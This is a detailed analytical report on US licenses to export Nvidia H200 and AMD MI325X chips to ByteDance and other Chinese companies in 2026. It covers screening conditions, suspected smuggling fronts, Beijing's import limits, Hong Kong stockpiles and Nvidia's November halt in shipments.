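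A check on who rents computing power does not stop China's military from downloading a model that a legitimate customer trained on H200s, because the military never opens an account. The January rule's limits on sharing weights would prevent this, if ByteDance obeyed them.

The restriction would still have gaps. Developers often train one model on text written by another, a method called distillation. ByteDance could use a model trained on H200s to produce millions of worked answers, and a second company could use those answers to train its own model on Chinese chips. The second model's weights would never have been on an H200, so the promise about weights would not clearly cover them. ByteDance's engineers could also spread what they learned from larger experiments when they changed jobs or published their results.

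ByteDance could also help the military without running any forbidden work on the H200s. For example, it could move Doubao's ordinary traffic to the new chips and rent the older chips this freed up to a defense laboratory. The laboratory would gain computing power because of the H200 sale, yet Nvidia's certifications about the H200s would remain true. There is no sign that ByteDance did this, but a condition attached to particular chips cannot easily prevent it.

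Mast opposed selling the chips at all. He told Axios that he did not want to sell China F-22 fighters or B-2 bombers to enrich defense contractors either. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, since a B-2 has no civilian use and ByteDance would mostly use H200s to recommend videos and answer questions. Huang argued that America gains from keeping China dependent on American technology. Even if he was right, that gain would have to outweigh the benefit to China's military, which customer checks would not remove.

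### The approved buyers on the Pentagon's list

Four of the approved buyers in the records that Mast's committee released on November 19 were on the Chinese military companies list: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that listed companies had received more than 30% of the chips sent to China. He said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review".

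His percentage is right for approvals. The four companies' licenses covered 272,000 of the about 880,000 chips approved, or 31%. But the records do not show how many of those chips were shipped, and Kessler had said in July that few had been.

A company on the Pentagon's 1260H list, named after the section of the defense act that created it, does not necessarily sell anything to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Pentagon can list a company because the PLA owns or controls it, or because the company contributes to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion. Research projects with China's industry ministry can be enough to count as a contribution.

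The list mainly limits the Pentagon's own purchases. Since June 30, 2026, the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through other suppliers takes effect a year later. Neither ban stops an American company from selling to listed companies. Export restrictions come from other rules, mainly the Entity List and the definition of a military end user, so BIS could approve the four companies without breaking the law.

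Some of them were also not yet on the list when BIS approved them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June, for example, after the approvals covered by the records. But this is only a partial defense, because the Pentagon also helps review export licenses. It had the chance to object to Alibaba's H200 license a few months before it named Alibaba a Chinese military company. The public records do not show what it recommended. Timing is no defense for Tencent's approval, because Tencent had been on the list since January 2025.

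Commerce and Nvidia responded to the criticism by citing the January rule and the license conditions, but neither explained why officials thought the four companies were safe customers. The approvals also seem inconsistent with the purpose of the KYC condition. ByteDance was supposed to check a small laboratory renting a few dozen chips for military ties, but BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries after the Pentagon had already tied Tencent to the military.

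### What is known about ByteDance

ByteDance was very probably not on the Pentagon's list in November 2026. The committee named the approved buyers that were on the list but did not name ByteDance, which BIS had also approved, though Mast had strong reason to include it if he could.

There is evidence that the Chinese state has influence over ByteDance. A state-backed investor has owned 1% of the company's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and appoints one of its directors. FDD writes that ByteDance has "extensive ties to Beijing", but gives no examples. The stake gives the state a say in a company that controls what hundreds of millions of people watch, but it is not evidence that ByteDance works for the PLA. In its November and early December statements about the H200 licenses, the committee does not accuse ByteDance of such work.

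Nothing public has cleared ByteDance either. BIS's approval means the government judged the risk acceptable under the conditions it set, but its reasons remain confidential. ByteDance's absence from the Pentagon's list is weak reassurance, since Alibaba was also absent until June. For the KYC condition, the more important unknown is who rents computing power from Volcano Engine. Showing that ByteDance itself does no military work would not answer that question.

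### The suspected smuggling fronts

Some of the evidence most awkward for the US government concerns companies that would handle the chips before ByteDance or any other buyer used them. An H200 has to be built into a server, and Nvidia's license applications named two little-known Chinese firms, New Matrix and Maginfra, that would help with the sales. Mast called them suspected "smuggling fronts" and said both were "fake companies", according to Inquisitr.

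The Trump administration gave New Matrix permission to build Nvidia's chips into AI computers, but New York Times reporters who went to the company's registered address found an empty gray shell in an industrial park outside Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their article).

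Corporate records linked New Matrix's owner to a Chinese private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024, according to a Taiwanese summary of the investigation, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026). Two analysts thought companies connected to the fund might have set up New Matrix as a cover. The reporters had found a similarly deserted office at Maginfra's address in September. Analysts suspected Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

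If that suspicion is correct, the suspended affiliates rule mattered because, without it, Inspur's listing did not by itself bar Maginfra. Officials would have had to discover the connection and decide that Inspur was taking part in the sale.

Visiting a company's registered address is one of the simplest checks, and two empty offices should have prompted questions before anyone approved either company. Yet all the Nvidia and AMD applications in the committee's records rated the risk of diversion as "low", Inquisitr reports. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing "the due diligence needed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The empty offices do not prove smuggling, since Chinese companies may register at one address and work at another, and the links to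 blacklisted firms rest on analysts' inferences. 彭 reports that nobody had been charged and that no public evidence showed H200s from New Matrix reaching a forbidden user.

Commerce replied that it carefully assesses the security risk of every application and had hired more than 90 additional enforcement staff in 2026. Nvidia said it would make no sense for China's military to rely on American technology. The procurement documents with requests for Nvidia chips suggest that some parts of the military were willing to rely on it.

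Teter told the committee that the Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use the two companies. When members raised the reports about smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If it makes no difference which Chinese organization ends up with a chip, the KYC condition has no purpose, and the government should either allow sales freely or ban them. The January rule is based on the assumption that it does matter, and it relies on Nvidia to certify that the wrong organizations will not get access. Nvidia may still do the screening, but since its top lawyer doubts the purpose, it probably won't think hard about how buyers could evade the checks.

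He also said that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be confirmed. He was speaking about another customer, Megaspeed, and Nvidia blocked sales to it in October 2025. His answer suggests that Nvidia would need clearer instructions about when to become suspicious than the January rule contains.

### Stronger safeguards and what they would cost

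Repeated physical inspections would be the most direct improvement. If inspectors counted the chips at short notice several times a year, ByteDance could not easily move a large number elsewhere. The US government would need more staff who understood data centers, and Beijing would have to let those staff in. Neither government could be sure that the other would keep to the arrangement during a trade dispute.

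Location checks would need fewer visits. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make them compulsory for exported advanced chips. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds (2 each way) can be at most about 400 kilometers away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

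Location checks would be of limited use for the H200s in China. A check that places a chip within a 400-kilometer radius can distinguish Beijing from Shanghai, but not a ByteDance data center from an army base across town. Even an exact position would not identify the person using the chip over a network. Location checks are better suited to catching chips smuggled between countries.

Tracking requirements would also alarm Beijing. Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the alleged risk that someone could track or remotely control its H20 chips, The Star reports. An official of China's semiconductor industry association later urged companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent". A US tracking requirement would have confirmed the suspicion and given Beijing another reason to keep the chips out.

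To learn about users, officials would need access to ByteDance's records. An outside auditor could compare the customer list with payments and usage, and look into customers with no visible business. There is a precedent for putting monitors inside a Chinese company. In 2018 the telecom equipment maker ZTE agreed to pay for a compliance team chosen by BIS, for ten years, after breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. But ZTE agreed because an American ban on selling it parts had brought its main business to a halt. ByteDance could do without the H200, and its customers and the Chinese authorities would both have reasons to object to American-appointed auditors reading its files. (A unit of ZTE was itself among the companies approved to buy advanced AI chips by July 2026, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.)

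A simpler option would be to forbid ByteDance to rent out the H200s, so that it could use them only for its own products. Auditors would then only have to check whether ByteDance had any outside customers, which is easier than judging whether each one has military ties. But smaller Chinese companies would lose a legal way to use the chips. The ban would also do nothing about orders from the Chinese state or military use of models that ByteDance trained for itself.

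## What became of the ByteDance license?

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved a license for Nvidia to send ByteDance 75,000 H200s. ByteDance had received only about 10,000 of them by August because Beijing was letting the chips into China in small batches. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

### Licenses without sales

The first H200 license that Nvidia announced, on February 25, covered only a small number of chips. According to Bloomberg Law, Nvidia left Chinese data centers out of its sales forecast for the coming quarter, and it was unclear whether Beijing would let even that small number into China. It is not publicly known whether ByteDance was one of the customers.

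More licenses followed within weeks. At the start of March, officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 chips per buyer. On March 17, Huang said Nvidia had licenses for "many customers" and had received orders, but on April 22 Lutnick testified that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. The two accounts seemed to conflict, and Senator Coons wrote to Lutnick to question his statements about the exports.

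Both men could have been right, because Huang was talking about licenses and orders while Lutnick was talking about sales. Before an H200 could reach a Chinese data center, BIS had to license the sale, the customer had to order the chip, and Beijing had to allow the import. Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect China's chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. This explanation suited Lutnick, since in February the reported obstacle had been his own government's terms. But Reuters' May report also described Beijing as holding back the purchases.

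The May report said that about ten buyers had been approved, including the online retailer JD.com, and that each could buy up to 75,000 chips. According to The Next Web, the report relied on three people briefed on the licenses. The US government had also approved Lenovo and Foxconn, two large electronics manufacturers, as distributors. Huang was a late addition to Trump's trip to Beijing that month, in an attempt to break the deadlock.

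Any help from the trip came slowly. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but called them "trivial". According to Quaggin, he was referring to "H200s and equivalents", which would include AMD's MI325X, so AMD had evidently delivered few of its chips too.

### What BIS had approved by May 11

The records that Mast published in November include a BIS summary, dated May 11, 2026, covering Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to J News Network, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, in 21 license applications. Of the approved chips, 579,868 were Nvidia's. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's figure of "almost 580,000".

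EconoTimes lists approvals for seven corporate groups. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 307,868 Nvidia chips for other buyers and none from AMD.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
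| Other buyers | 307,868 | – |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

If none of the other buyers got more than 75,000 chips, there must have been at least five of them. With the five Nvidia customers in the table, that makes at least ten, which fits what Reuters' sources said in May.

ByteDance appears in the records under two names. Nvidia's approval is for Beijing Bytedance Technology, and AMD's is for Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, which ByteDance wholly owns. Tencent's approvals are split in the same way between Tencent Technology and a subsidiary, Oriental Power Holdings.

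Seven of the nine listed approvals are for 75,000 chips and the other two are for fewer, so BIS apparently applied the cap to each supplier or each legal entity, not to a whole corporate group. ByteDance could therefore buy 150,000 chips, half from each supplier.

### When BIS approved the sale, and on what terms

EconoTimes gives no approval date for either ByteDance license. BIS could have issued Nvidia's license at any time between early February, when Nvidia had reportedly not accepted the terms, and May 11. Huang's remark about "many customers" makes a date before March 17 plausible, but he did not name ByteDance.

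The final wording of the KYC condition remains unknown, but the approved volume can be compared with demand. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, nearly six times as many as BIS approved it to send. If ByteDance was ready to order more than 200,000, as Tom's Hardware had reported, BIS approved Nvidia to send it fewer than half that number.

The license was still valuable. At the reported price of $20,000 per chip, 75,000 H200s would cost $1.5 billion and bring the US government $375 million in tariffs. But $1.5 billion is about a tenth of the 100 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026. Even if Beijing had let in every chip, ByteDance would have had to spend most of that budget elsewhere, such as on leased data centers abroad.

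The BIS tables, which the committee released in November, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11. By November, ByteDance had received some H200s. The records don't show how many chips left the United States after May, and there is no public count of AMD's deliveries to ByteDance.

### Could Nvidia have shipped all the approved chips?

The January rule's 50% limit could have stopped Nvidia from using all its licenses. Every H200 has the same processing performance, so applying the limit is a matter of counting chips:

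579,868 ÷ 0.5 = 1,159,736

Nvidia would therefore need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to US customers since the chip's launch before it could send the last approved chip to China. ByteDance's 75,000 chips would account for 150,000 of them. AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs to US customers to export all 300,000 of its approved chips, which was probably harder because AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

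Nvidia doesn't publish how many H200s it has shipped to US customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had estimated that the rule would let about 890,000 H200s and similar chips into China. BIS approved 879,868, or 99% of that. This suggests that BIS approved roughly as many chips as its rule could allow, though the match may be a coincidence, since IAPS worked from outside estimates and the rule applies the limit to each chip model separately.

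If so, the approval rate of about one chip in four is weak evidence of careful screening, because BIS would have had to refuse or cut most of the requests even if it had trusted every buyer. It could have granted them all only if the two companies had shipped about 6.9 million of these chips to US customers.

### Beijing's import limits

ByteDance also needed the Chinese government's permission. In January, soon after the US opened the way to licenses, Chinese customs held up H200 shipments. On January 28 Beijing partly relented and approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026).

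On paper, this was more than the US government later allowed. BIS approved 225,000 Nvidia chips for the same three companies, or 375,000 chips including AMD's. So in January, ByteDance might have expected the US government to be the tighter constraint.

But Beijing had attached conditions to its approval. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, called the Chinese licenses "restrictive" and noted that other companies were still waiting for similar approval. By May, Beijing was telling the industry to hold off. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

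Beijing was weighing the growth of its own chipmakers against its technology companies' need for computing power. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, judged that domestic chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough, especially for the large companies that build foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). Even Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said importing advanced chips could ease the pressure.

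Rationing let Beijing give some H200s to the companies that most needed them while steering the rest of the market toward Chinese suppliers. MERICS observed that domestic products were already attracting smaller firms with less urgent needs. Rationing would also explain why ByteDance was among the first companies allowed to order in January and among the first to receive chips in the summer, but got so few.

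ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by August 19, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. Other Chinese companies expected to get similar quantities soon, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. For ByteDance, the delivery was 13% of the Nvidia chips BIS had approved and was worth about $200 million at the reported price. In December 2025, before the dispute over the terms began, the Financial Times had expected ByteDance to buy 20,000 chips, twice as many as it had received.

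### Why Hong Kong?

Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their American-approved chips out of the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that each company's allowance was up to 100,000 chips. BIS had approved 75,000 from Nvidia for ByteDance. The newspaper may have rounded up or counted something else, or BIS may have raised the limit after May.

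US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a shipment there could meet the requirement that the chips go to China. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as a separate territory, so chips stored there have not entered the mainland. A ByteDance data center in Hong Kong might therefore avoid the conflict that Blockport described, in which the US required buyers to use the chips in China and Beijing required them to use the chips outside it. Engineers in Beijing could use the data center over a network.

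Tom's Hardware wrote that Hong Kong could not supply enough electricity for the chips that had to stay there. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so 75,000 of them would need about 53 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or the rest of the servers. Ten companies each running that many would need about 525 megawatts for the chips alone. Most buyers allowed to bring H200s to Hong Kong would therefore have been unable to use them at full scale.

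Reuters reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. That is more than the 579,868 Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May, even without counting those that had reached the mainland. BIS may have approved more sales after May, or the estimate may be too high.

In mid-July Kessler said that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so nearly all 600,000 would have had to arrive in under four months. That schedule is tight but possible, since Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s in August that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

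The tariff is another reason for caution about the reported number of chips. If that many came through the United States, as the January rule requires, the tariff on them was about $3 billion. Either someone risked that much on Beijing changing its mind, or fewer chips were waiting than reported. The US government would have kept the money even if no chips reached a customer in China.

### Nvidia's last reported sales

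On November 17 Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Given how little had shipped by mid-July, this was probably most of what the company earned under the H200 licenses.

$2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips at $20,000 each. Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means five, that is about 50,000 chips, and Nvidia would have had to charge about $48,000 for each to earn $2.4 billion. Some of the revenue therefore probably came from other buyers, from more expensive systems containing the chips, or from chips that had not yet reached the mainland. Nvidia could have recorded a sale when a distributor such as Lenovo took the chips, even if Beijing had not yet let the final customer import them.

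But Nvidia can't have recorded most of the reported Hong Kong stock as sold in that quarter. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion, five times its licensed sales. It is unclear from the reports who owned the rest or whether ByteDance had already paid for any of them.

### The halt in November

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on the same earnings call that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Its sales forecast included none. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before.

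Nvidia also announced a board committee that day to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He could have meant policy in Washington, Beijing or both.

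There is no public sign that the US government had withdrawn the licenses. After the committee released the BIS records two days later, Nvidia said that "despite receiving some licenses", it had stopped the shipments. That wording suggests Nvidia still held the licenses, and it did not need the government's consent to leave them unused.

Beijing's import limits could have been reason enough for Nvidia to stop, but they do not by themselves explain why it stopped when it did. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would have added to the tariff bill without bringing in new customers. But Beijing had restricted imports all year, and Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products in the previous quarter.

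New US rules had come out on November 16, the day before the earnings call. They appear to be the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which covers data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. ByteDance's license covered a different way of getting computing power, so the rule did not stop Nvidia from sending ByteDance the H200s that BIS had already approved.

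The new rule threatened ByteDance's main alternative, leasing data centers abroad, because those leases could now need a license too. Within two days, the halt and the rule had put both of ByteDance's legal sources of powerful Nvidia chips in doubt.

In July, Kessler described the H200 exports as "trivial". ByteDance had received 10,000 of the chips by August, though it may have had fewer when he spoke. The rule's threshold for what BIS now considered significant when a Chinese company rented computing power abroad was equal to about 760 H200s, so ByteDance's 10,000 were about 13 times that amount. BIS was willing to regulate far smaller amounts of computing power outside China than it had licensed for use inside.

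Officials remained interested in Nvidia's Chinese business after the halt. On November 19 EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company. Bonta's office was examining whether advanced Nvidia chips had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. Congress was also still considering giving itself the power to block future H200 licenses.

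Nvidia had not announced a resumption of shipments by December 5, 2026. Such licenses usually last four years, so ByteDance's could remain valid until 2030 unless BIS or Congress cancels it. According to the last reported figures, ByteDance had not received about 65,000 of its 75,000 H200s.
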